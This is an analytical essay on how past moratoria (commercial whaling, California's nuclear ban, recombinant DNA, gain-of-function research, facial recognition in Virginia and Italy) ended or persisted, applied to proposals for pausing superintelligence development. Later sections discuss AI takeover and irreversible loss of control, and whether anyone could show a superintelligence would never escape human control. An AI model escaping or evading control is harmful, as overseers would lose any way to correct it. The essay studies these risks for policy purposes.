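In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, declined because it preferred to manage each species and stock separately. *Whither Whaling?*, a 1992 guest editorial, explains that the Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982 after problems in managing the hunt and uncertainty about the state of the stocks.

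The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. The Commission was to keep this "under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. The amendments gave no population size at which hunting could resume and committed the Commission only to considering a change, so the moratorium continued after 1990.

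The International Whaling Commission itself decides whether the condition for ending its moratorium has been met, and changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982, 25 members voted for the moratorium, 7 voted against and 5 abstained. Lifting it requires the same three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place.

The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catch limits. Its central formula is:

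catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

P is the estimated number of whales in a stock, D is that number as a share of the stock's size before whaling, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. For an illustrative stock of 50,000 whales at 70% of its original size, with a μ of 0.01, the limit would be 3 × 0.01 × (0.70 − 0.54) × 50,000 = 240 whales a year. Survey data never determine these values exactly, so the procedure sets the limit below the middle of the plausible range.

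In 1994 the International Whaling Commission announced that it had accepted the procedure but would not consider catch limits above zero until it had completed other work, including a system of inspectors and observers. That requirement is not in the 1982 text. The Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) traces it back at least to 1992, when members accepted a draft of the catch formula and reaffirmed their conditions for using it. An older Commission page, *The 'moratorium'*, explains that somebody had to make sure whalers did not exceed the agreed limits.

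Requiring an inspection scheme was reasonable, since no formula can protect whales if countries falsify their catch. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had hidden well over 100,000 kills from the Commission. The requirement also looked easy to meet at first. A Commission spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that members would develop the scheme that year and that hunting might resume about two years later.

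Governments never agreed on a scheme. They argued about who would pay for observers, whether to trace whale meat by its DNA, and whether adopting the scheme would automatically lift the moratorium on commercial whaling. Countries that opposed all commercial whaling had little reason to compromise, because the moratorium continued without an agreement. The Commission also refused smaller exceptions, including a 1999 request for an interim quota of 50 minke whales for Japanese coastal communities (International Whaling Commission, 2000).

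In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies narrowly won a vote on a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary" (Kenny, *Whaling moratorium threatened*). A simple majority could pass a declaration but not change a catch limit. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, argues from the whaling side that whales are not endangered and that the moratorium is full of contradictions. Japan tried again in 2018, and the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that members did not adopt catch limits for the species it proposed. The vote was 27 to 41, and Japan would have needed 51 of the 68 votes to succeed.

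Some countries hunted whales despite the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to the 1982 decision, was therefore not bound by it, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan hunted for decades under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The zero limit still binds the members that accepted it.

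### Nuclear plants in California

California's legislature adopted its moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1976, six years before the whaling moratorium. It did so by amending the law that had created the state's Energy Commission, as the Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) recounts in its case for repeal. The moratorium exempted reactors at the existing Diablo Canyon and San Onofre sites.

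Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code prohibits building a new nuclear plant until the Energy Commission finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". High-level waste is mainly spent fuel, which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The responsible federal agency must also have approved the disposal method. The Energy Commission then reports its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it by majority vote within a fixed period.

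Preparation can continue during the halt. Section 25524.1 of the California Public Resources Code, a companion provision on reprocessing and storing fuel, lets the Energy Commission receive and process applications before the provision's conditions are met. Until then, the Commission may not grant a certificate, and permanent construction may not start.

The moratorium specifies a criterion, a judge, a default and a way to challenge the judge's finding, which is more than most calls for an AI moratorium specify. It also defines disposal so that an approved and demonstrated method is enough, even if no waste site has opened.

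California's condition is still unmet after fifty years. The state's Energy Commission decided in 1978 that nobody had demonstrated a method of permanent waste disposal, and it has not found otherwise since. The federal government later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent site but abandoned the project around 2010. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, confirms that the country still has no permanent site but describes interim storage as safe and well regulated. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, which an engineer might call a demonstration. The statute also requires federal approval, however, and neither California nor a company that wants to build a reactor can force the federal government to give it.

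The wording survived a challenge in the US Supreme Court in 1983. Two utilities argued that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The Court agreed but upheld the halt because California had an economic reason for it. Plants with nowhere to send their waste might become unexpectedly expensive or have to shut. The same condition would probably have been struck down if the legislature had justified it by the danger of radiation.

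In 2026 California's legislature considered a bill to exempt advanced reactors from the state's nuclear moratorium. The American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* reports that the bill's supporters wanted to remove obstacles, not to force anyone to invest. The bill failed. Haakon Williams, a campaigner quoted in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, welcomed the defeat and said the country was "no closer to a responsible solution" for spent fuel.

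Lifting California's nuclear moratorium might not change much. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that no utility or independent power producer in the state had shown any interest in such an expensive technology (*California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026). If he is right, the moratorium has lasted partly because few well-funded companies were trying to end it. That may be changing, since an opponent of the bill blamed the new interest in nuclear power on AI data centres.

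### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, into bacteria. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread.

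The postponement was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods of preventing the altered DNA from spreading. Because either condition was enough, scientists with good containment could resume work without first proving the experiments harmless.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous for any laboratory of the time. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines.

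The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. They combined these with three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA under natural conditions.

That standard was strict but still allowed some risk. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so if someone spilled all of it, about 10,000 could still pass on the DNA. The physical barriers were meant to make such a spill unlikely. NIH accepted a level of risk it considered tolerable for each type of experiment, and continued to prohibit the types it thought no barrier could make tolerable.

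Those who judged whether the research could resume were mostly people who wanted to do it, or the agency that funded it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied with this, and in July 1976, two weeks after NIH published its guidelines, the city council imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A review board of local residents with no stake in the research heard evidence for months and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. The council lifted its moratorium in February 1977.

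As experience grew without a known disaster, NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s many experiments needed only basic precautions. Revised versions still apply to institutions that receive NIH money for such research. Berg's letter had asked for a better evaluation of the hazards, which therefore came mostly after the pause, from experiments done under containment. Researchers could learn this way because they could start with the experiments least likely to cause harm.

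### Gain-of-function research

Forty years after Berg's letter, the US government paused some gain-of-function experiments. These experiments give a virus new or stronger abilities, for example to find out whether bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily.

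The funding pause would last until broad deliberation had led to a new federal policy. This condition was purely legal and procedural, so no virus or laboratory had to pass a test. The government that imposed the pause would also write the policy that ended it. An agency head could exempt urgent work on public health or national security.

The government's biosecurity advisory board commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. In May 2016 the board reported that a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. In January 2017 the White House told agencies that they could resume funding once they adopted a suitable review procedure. The health department adopted one in December 2017, and NIH lifted its pause the same day.

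This procedure replaced the pause with something like a licensing system. A panel examined proposed experiments likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. It had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. These questions resemble the tests of necessity and proportionality in human-rights law.

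The procedure had gaps that the exit condition did not prevent. The funding agency decided which proposals to send to the panel, and it sent very few. The panel worked largely in private. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the health department for not explaining how to tell whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a virus. The procedure also did not cover privately funded research.

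On 5 May 2025, a day before a stricter review policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension. His executive order covered federally funded research that met its definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin, not just influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran. The domestic suspension was to last at least until the White House science office replaced the review policy, which it was due to do within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

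The exit condition was again the adoption of a policy. As in the UN calls, the words "at least until" made adoption necessary but not sufficient for ending the moratorium. Because the 2017 decision had relied on a procedure, a new president who distrusted that procedure could reverse the decision without showing that any experiment had gone wrong.

### Facial recognition in Virginia

In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later statute expressly authorised it. The restriction did not cover the state police. Only the legislature could meet the condition it had set, and it did so within a year. A statute that took effect in July 2022 replaced the restriction with rules on how police could use the technology.

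Those rules require a technical test that the 2021 restriction did not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, must have put the software through its face recognition tests, so an accuracy report written by police or suppliers is not enough. The software must have scored at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of images, with only minimal differences in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

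The 98% figure is a limited measure of accuracy because a user can raise the share of people the software finds by lowering the match threshold, which also produces more false matches. The statute sets no maximum rate of false matches and does not require police to use the threshold from the federal test. A supplier can also rely on good results with one relevant set of images even if its software did worse on another. The statute sets no numerical limit for "minimal" differences between groups.

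The limits on use probably protect people more than the accuracy test does. Police may search for a suspect or identify a victim, among other listed purposes, but may not use the technology to track people in public in real time. They cannot use a match to establish probable cause, so they need other evidence to get a warrant to arrest someone or search a home. Each force must also publish figures on its searches every year.

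The moratorium therefore ended for searches of stored images, while the live tracking that most worries the UN remained prohibited. A legislature can lift a moratorium for only some uses whenever it can separate the uses its rules make acceptable from the rest.

### Facial recognition in Italy

Italy also adopted a moratorium in 2021. Parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, and in private premises open to the public, until legislation on the subject came into force or until 31 December 2023, whichever came first. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2025.

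No such law was in force on 31 December 2025 either, and the government's annual decree on expiring deadlines did not include the moratorium. The Chamber of Deputies later added an amendment that extends it to 31 December 2027, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *A.S. 1812* (2026). The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato Decreto Milleproroghe 2026* (2026) states that changes of this kind took effect only on the day after publication. The moratorium therefore seems to have lapsed for up to two months, during which only general data protection law restricted the cameras.

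Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian rights groups, welcomed the extension but wants a permanent ban. It explains that the owner of a cinema or supermarket still cannot install facial recognition. Police can use it to prevent or prosecute crimes if the data protection authority gives a favourable opinion, and judicial authorities do not need one. The coalition complains that the government has repeatedly invoked state secrecy when asked how police use the technology, which makes it hard to check whether police obey the rules.

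During the halt, public bodies bought equipment to use once it ended. L'Identità's *Il riconoscimento facciale?* claims that Italy spent enormous sums on smart cameras that the law forbade anyone to switch on. It puts Interior Ministry funding for municipal video surveillance at about €80 million between 2023 and 2025, though not all of that paid for facial recognition. It argues that extending the halt protected these investments by avoiding a ban that would have made the cameras obsolete. The purchases also gave town halls and suppliers a reason to want the halt lifted.

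The rules for police changed in 2026. A country could use the exceptions to the EU's ban on real-time identification only after passing its own law. In June the Italian government sent Parliament a draft, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). An expert submission to the Camera dei Deputati (2026) called biometric identification the draft's most problematic part. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that the plan divided the governing coalition and the cabinet approved it on 4 August, with some changes after a warning from the EU.

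The decree came into force on 30 September. Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026) explains that police may now use real-time identification in cases set by law, for example to find fugitives or people suspected of certain serious crimes. They need authorisation from a judicial authority, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) also emphasises. At some venues and events, operators can link face images to the identity details on people's tickets. Police may search those images after a crime, and the system deletes them after seven days.

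This decree probably does not meet the moratorium's exit condition. The rights coalition describes the condition as a comprehensive law on the subject, but the decree deals with policing, most of which was already outside the moratorium. On that reading, a supermarket has to wait until Parliament passes another law or until the end of 2027, whichever comes first. A camera supplier could argue that the decree is "legislation on the subject" and that the moratorium is already over. The 2021 provision does not name anyone to settle the question in advance, so if someone switched on the cameras, the data protection authority or a court would have to decide.

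### What ended the halts

| Moratorium | Exit condition | Who judged | Was it met? | What ended it or kept it in place | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling, decided 1982 | Review on scientific advice; later also an inspection scheme | Whaling Commission, by three-quarters of votes | Catch procedure yes, inspection scheme no | No agreement on inspection; too few votes for new limits | In force; Norway and Japan hunt outside it |
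| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Demonstrated and federally approved means of waste disposal | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | No | No approved disposal method; repeal efforts failed | In force; a bill for an exemption failed in 2026 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists, then NIH | Yes, through containment | Guidelines that matched containment to risk, 1976 | Guidelines relaxed, but still apply |
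| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new federal policy after deliberation | White House and funding agencies | Yes | Review procedure, 2017 | New and broader suspension ordered in 2025 |
| Police facial recognition in Virginia, 2021 | A statute authorising use | State legislature | Yes | Statute with an accuracy test and limits on use, 2022 | Listed uses allowed, real-time tracking prohibited |
| Facial recognition in Italy, 2021 | Legislation on the subject, or a final date | Nobody named | Doubtful; the 2026 decree covers police | Parliament moved the final date | Extended to the end of 2027 |

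All three halts that ended did so when an authority adopted rules for the activity, though none of those authorities had found it safe in general. NIH and the Virginia legislature included technical standards in their rules, but they could choose standards that laboratories and software were able to meet.

Ending the moratoria on whaling and on new nuclear plants in California required agreement from parties whom supporters of lifting them could not overrule. Scientists produced a procedure for setting whale catch limits, but a minority of governments could block any new limit. California could not approve a nuclear waste disposal method for the federal government. Whether the conditions were legal or technical explains less about why the moratoria lasted than one might expect, because the whaling talks completed their main technical task and then stalled on inspection and enforcement, which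 are legal and procedural matters.

Italy does not fit this explanation well. Its Parliament could have passed a comprehensive law by an ordinary majority at any time since 2021, but it moved the deadline instead. If a legislature finds delay more convenient, its power to meet the condition is of little use to people who want the halt to end.

The pattern could easily be a coincidence. In four of the six cases (recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, Virginia and Italy), one national or state authority could adopt the missing rules by an ordinary decision. All three halts that ended are among those four. If the three had been picked at random from the six, the chance of that would be:

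(4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4) = 24 ÷ 120 = 1 in 5

Even that calculation makes the explanation look stronger than it is, because the explanation came after the outcomes were known. Someone who tried several explanations on six cases would probably find one that fitted.

Another possible explanation is that the moratoria that ended were the ones powerful groups most wanted to end. Biologists were eager to resume their experiments and had influence with the agencies that set the rules, while no California utility was pressing to build a reactor and few countries still wanted to hunt whales. If this explanation is right, the wording of the exit conditions mattered less than demand for the activity, and a moratorium on frontier AI would face far more pressure than the one on whaling did.

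The choice of cases also affects the result. These six are well documented and had explicit exit conditions, which excludes moratoria that people forgot or ignored. Flu researchers, for example, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 that lasted about a year. A fairer test would list every moratorium of a given type before looking at how any ended. It would also record what happened afterwards, since a halt that ends quickly under weak rules may do more harm than one that lasts too long.

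## Can either kind of condition ever be clearly met?

"Clearly met" can mean three things. The first is that the criterion is precise enough that people who agree on all the facts would also agree on whether it is met. The second is that someone can get the evidence. The third is that someone has the authority to settle the question, so that everyone has to act on the answer, including those who think it is wrong. A condition can do well in one of these senses and badly in another.

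| Condition | Is the criterion determinate? | Can anyone get the evidence? | Can anyone close the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament has passed a statute on facial recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes, though few people would need to ask |
| Live scanning at a station is proportionate | No | Partly; people who stay away are hard to count | Yes, the highest court |
| At most one false alert per 100,000 passers-by, at a stated threshold and watchlist size | Yes | Yes, with enough volunteers | Only if a law names a judge, who could still be wrong |
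| 90% of a named panel of experts put the risk below a set figure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the panel could be wrong about the risk |
| A superintelligence would never try to escape human control | Mostly | Not by any known method | No |

Legal conditions are often hard to meet clearly in the first sense, since judges who accept the same facts can still disagree about proportionality. But a court can end the dispute, because its ruling helps determine whether a legal claim is true. If the UK Supreme Court held that a police policy was an adequate legal basis for live facial recognition, the policy would be an adequate basis in British law. Critics could say the judges had reasoned badly, but every lower court would have to reject the claim that the police had no legal basis.

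A court ruling is final only for the authorities of one country, only on the points the parties argued, and only until parliament changes the law. The UN calls for a moratorium do not designate anyone to judge whether their conditions are met, so a court can settle that question only once a state has written the moratorium into its own law.

A regulator's ruling does not change whether a technical claim is true. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's decision gave customers access to the model but did not show whether it was safe. Approval by a government agency with full legal power over the release would not have shown this either.

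Drafters can give a technical condition a final judge by rewriting it as an institutional one, such as "the agency has certified that the system is safe". Everyone can then tell whether the condition is met, but the certificate may be mistaken. Giving an agency the authority to certify also doesn't produce the evidence it needs. California's Energy Commission has had the power to make its finding on nuclear waste since the 1970s and still hasn't made it.

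### Are the conditions bans in disguise?

Someone who suspects that a moratorium on biometric surveillance is really a ban could argue as follows:

1. The police may scan a public space only if doing so is necessary and proportionate.
2. To find one wanted person, the cameras have to process the face of everybody who passes.
3. Processing the faces of people whom nobody suspects of anything is never proportionate.
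4. No safeguard or gain in accuracy removes the need to process everybody.
5. The police can therefore never meet the condition, and the moratorium never ends.

Nobody disputes that the cameras process every face, so the argument depends on whether this is always disproportionate. Amnesty International (2020) argues that it is, because it considers bulk monitoring without individual suspicion to be indiscriminate mass surveillance, which is "never a proportionate interference" with privacy or free assembly.

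Two official bodies came close to the same position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces, "in any context". They wrote that they "cannot discern" how the practice could meet the necessity and proportionality requirements.

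They also rejected the police exceptions in the EU's draft AI Act. In a large city, they argued, the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify running the cameras continuously. A rule that allowed scanning only for serious crimes would therefore permit scanning all the time. They thought searching recordings later instead of live video would help little, because people would have the same reason to stay away from a political protest.

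The opinion was advisory, and the EU's legislators did not follow it; the final Act has narrow exceptions. The UN High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) was not fully persuaded either. It cites the opinion on how remote biometric recognition undermines people's ability to go about unobserved, and welcomes efforts to limit or ban real-time use of the technology, but still recommends a moratorium.

Amnesty International (2021) and more than 170 other organisations demanded a ban in an open letter. They rejected a moratorium, arguing that further investigation would only confirm that the technology is incompatible with human rights. They wrote that no safeguards "could ever fully eliminate the threat". That is true of most police powers, and it would not make every use of the technology disproportionate. They also claimed that the harm will always vastly outweigh any benefit. This would make every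 use disproportionate, but it is much harder to defend because it has to hold for a two-hour search for a kidnapped child as well as for a permanent network of cameras.

Courts have found intrusive measures proportionate. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal accepted that two deployments of face scanning were proportionate. British law therefore does not treat face scanning as disproportionate in principle, although the judges might not accept its use across a whole city.

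Airports also search everyone's luggage to find a few weapons, and most people accept this. A campaigner could reply that a luggage search doesn't reveal who someone is meeting or which protest they attended. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the answer depends on what the police learn and keep, as well as how many people they scan. If so, a narrow enough use might pass. Amnesty disagrees and still calls live facial recognition a "mode of mass surveillance", according to Biometric Update's *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement*.

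The argument about superintelligence has a different weak point:

1. The halt may end only when developers can show with high confidence that a superintelligence would stay under control.
2. Tests on weaker systems do not show how a far more capable one would behave.
3. Developers cannot test a superintelligence without building it, which the halt prohibits.
4. Nobody will ever have a theory that could take the place of such a test.
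5. Developers can therefore never meet the condition.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a US group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, accept much of this, but not that safety can never be clearly demonstrated. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, "even in theory". But he wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment, which suggests he doesn't think the problem is insoluble. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and doubts that high confidence is only a year or two away.

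Their colleagues' proposals also look more like moratoria than bans. "We're not exactly de-growthers", the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Larsen and Dean (2026) say in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting the computation companies spend on making AI more capable could delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI progress, by about a year. They say this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to put a more durable policy in place. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes one such policy, the group's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years.

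Someone who believes that researchers have not yet worked out how to control a superintelligence is asking for a moratorium, even if it lasts for decades. Only people who think, as Stephen Fry does, that nobody could ever control one are in effect asking for a ban.

### Tolerable risk

The usual reply to both arguments is that regulators don't demand certainty from other dangerous technologies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks AI companies that might endanger everyone should have to produce safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the views are his own.

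Aviation has such a standard. American and European regulators expect the probability of a technical failure that would destroy an airliner to be about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to show this by testing alone. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Developers of frontier AI can't yet do this, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Aviation shows that society can accept a risk above zero, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the risk of a superintelligence.

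Amodei believes developers can bring the risk low enough. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. He writes that they can never reduce the risk to zero, but that the right choices can make it "very small". thezvi complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei also gives no figure, so nobody could use "very small" as a criterion for lifting a moratorium.

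In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says he would probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. This condition doesn't require proof that superintelligence is safe. Inspectors could test parts of it, for example by ordering a company to shut down its largest training run and timing the shutdown. A company that passed would have shown that it can stop, but it might still not know when it should.

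### How sure must the decision-maker be?

How small a risk has to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. The decision-maker could lift the moratorium when the exit condition does not hold, at a cost of L, or keep it when the condition does hold, at a cost of B. The second cost consists mainly of the benefits that people miss while they wait. If p is the probability that the condition holds, then:

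expected cost of lifting = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of waiting = p × B

Lifting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × L < p × B

L < p × (L + B)

p > L / (L + B)

If wrongly lifting the moratorium is as bad as wrongly keeping it, the decision-maker should lift it once the condition is more likely than not to hold, which is the ordinary standard of proof in a civil court. If wrongly lifting it is 99 times as bad (L = 99B), the threshold is 99%. If it is a million times as bad, the decision-maker can accept at most about a one-in-a-million chance of error.

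As the loss L grows without limit, the confidence required to end the moratorium approaches 100%. No finite amount of testing can make anyone completely certain, so people who treat the loss as infinite are asking for a permanent ban, even if they call it a moratorium. For any finite loss, there is some level of confidence at which the moratorium should end, although it may be far beyond anything researchers can show today.

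We can also use the formula to work out what ratio of harms a given standard of proof implies. The 2023 open letter called for protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If that means 95% confidence, it implies that wrongly resuming is 19 times as bad as needlessly waiting. Few people who fear human extinction would accept such a low ratio, so the criminal standard of proof may be too weak for this purpose. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. At those odds, going ahead makes sense only if a takeover is no worse than a needless delay.

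The harm from a mistake also depends on how soon somebody can correct it. Suppose wrongly lifting a moratorium does 5 units of harm a year and needlessly keeping it does 1. The table counts the harm over ten years.

| How long each mistake lasts | L | B | Threshold for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both last ten years | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Wrongful lifting lasts one year, needless waiting lasts ten | 5 | 10 | 33% |
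| Wrongful lifting lasts ten years, needless waiting lasts one | 50 | 1 | 98% |

A power to reimpose the moratorium therefore lowers the standard of proof for ending it. A city whose watchdog would notice a problem and switch off the cameras within a year can reasonably take more risk than a city without one. With superintelligence, regular reviews could soon end a needless halt, but nobody might be able to correct a wrongful restart. Even if both mistakes did equal harm each year, this difference would justify a strict standard.

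### Who sets the costs?

A company that judges whether it has met its own condition has a reason to understate L. Suppose society would lose 99 units from a catastrophe and 1 from a needless delay. The right threshold is then 99%. If the company can lose at most its total assets, worth 4 units, and would lose 1 unit in sales from the delay, its own threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. It could resume work at twenty times the risk society should accept, even if everyone in the company was honest about the evidence.

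Competition makes this worse because it gives the company more to lose by waiting, even though a rival's release does not make the company's own model safer. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

People also disagree about B. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, favour preparing to slow down, but they warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a slowdown could postpone new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. However, people could keep using existing models during a halt to frontier development, and Semafor's writer thinks those are enough for years of economic growth. B should therefore include only what more capable models would add. A halt would delay most of that rather than prevent it, but some patients would die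 before a delayed cure arrived.

Amodei objects to a pause because it risks losing a race to authoritarian states and because it would mean losing AI's benefits. thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his main concern is the race, which a treaty could address. If he would not, he must think the lost benefits alone outweigh the remaining risk.

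A legislature is a better choice than a company, because voters bear both harms and can replace its members. It could set the threshold in advance and leave an expert agency to estimate the probability. But a national legislature would still choose for people in other countries, who would also suffer in a catastrophe but have no vote.

### Objections to the formula

The formula assumes that nothing dangerous happens while a government waits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder, and that could happen if a less careful rival caught up. To include this risk, let r be the probability that waiting ends in the same catastrophe, for example because another country builds the system. Waiting then costs rL + pB, and the threshold becomes:

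p > (1 − r) × L / (L + B)

Carlsmith gives illustrative numbers for a race between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country rushes ahead and wins, and 10% if both go slowly. With L = 99B, the threshold is about 40% when the rival is rushing and 89% when it is not. Your system has a 50% chance of being safe, so the formula favours building it in the first case and waiting in the second. Carlsmith uses the example to show that cooperation may be easier than people think, since each country does better by going slowly as long as the other does.

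The AI Futures position is much the same. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If that fails and China seems determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. The evidence needed to restart therefore depends partly on politics, even when the condition for ending the pause is purely technical.

Treating the loss as infinite also prevents the formula from ranking the two choices. Waiting carries some small chance of catastrophe too, so both would have an infinite expected loss. Anyone who wants to use the formula has to choose a finite value for human survival, even if that value is very large and choosing it is uncomfortable.

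The formula also treats lifting as a single decision, though a government could allow development to resume in stages. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, proposes ending a pause once it is clear how to progress some amount further with negligible catastrophic risk, and pausing again before going beyond that. Developers learn something from each step about the next, but the risks accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of completing all of them safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The limit on risk should therefore apply to the whole sequence.

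Nobody can measure p for a superintelligence the way a laboratory measures a false-alert rate. Lifland expects that officials deciding whether to block a model will have to make contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment, though he still prefers this to leaving the decision to companies. The formula can't remove that judgement, but it can make people state separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, so that others can see where they disagree.

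For human rights, the problem is adding up harms and benefits at all. If the police wrongly stop members of a small minority while everybody else enjoys slightly safer stations, the total benefits of the cameras may outweigh the harms. Human-rights law does not let the state justify the interference on that basis alone. It protects the essence of a right however large the benefit, and better crime figures cannot make up for a missing legal basis. The formula can help with uncertain facts, such as whether the software is biased, but a court still has to decide what the law allows.

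### Harm that nobody can remedy

Human-rights law requires an effective remedy because some violations will happen despite good safeguards. If officers wrongly arrest a passenger, a court can declare the arrest unlawful, order the police to delete the data and award compensation. These remedies cannot give the passenger back the lost day, but they can repair part of the harm and prevent a repetition. A government can therefore end a moratorium on cameras without showing that no officer will ever misuse them.

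This reasoning does not carry over to a permanent loss of control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. He supports a halt until there is scientific consensus on safety. After such a loss there might be no court that could give the system orders, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so all the protection has to come beforehand.

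Legal liability has the same limit. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This gives them a reason to prevent a data leak or a damaging cyberattack, but little extra reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed their assets, because a bankrupt company would pay no more if the disaster killed a million people instead of ten thousand.

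Even officials with the power to stop development may act too late if they wait for clear evidence of danger. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still go over because the brakes work more slowly than expected. A capability threshold for superintelligence therefore needs to leave time to notice a problem, agree on it and shut the systems down.

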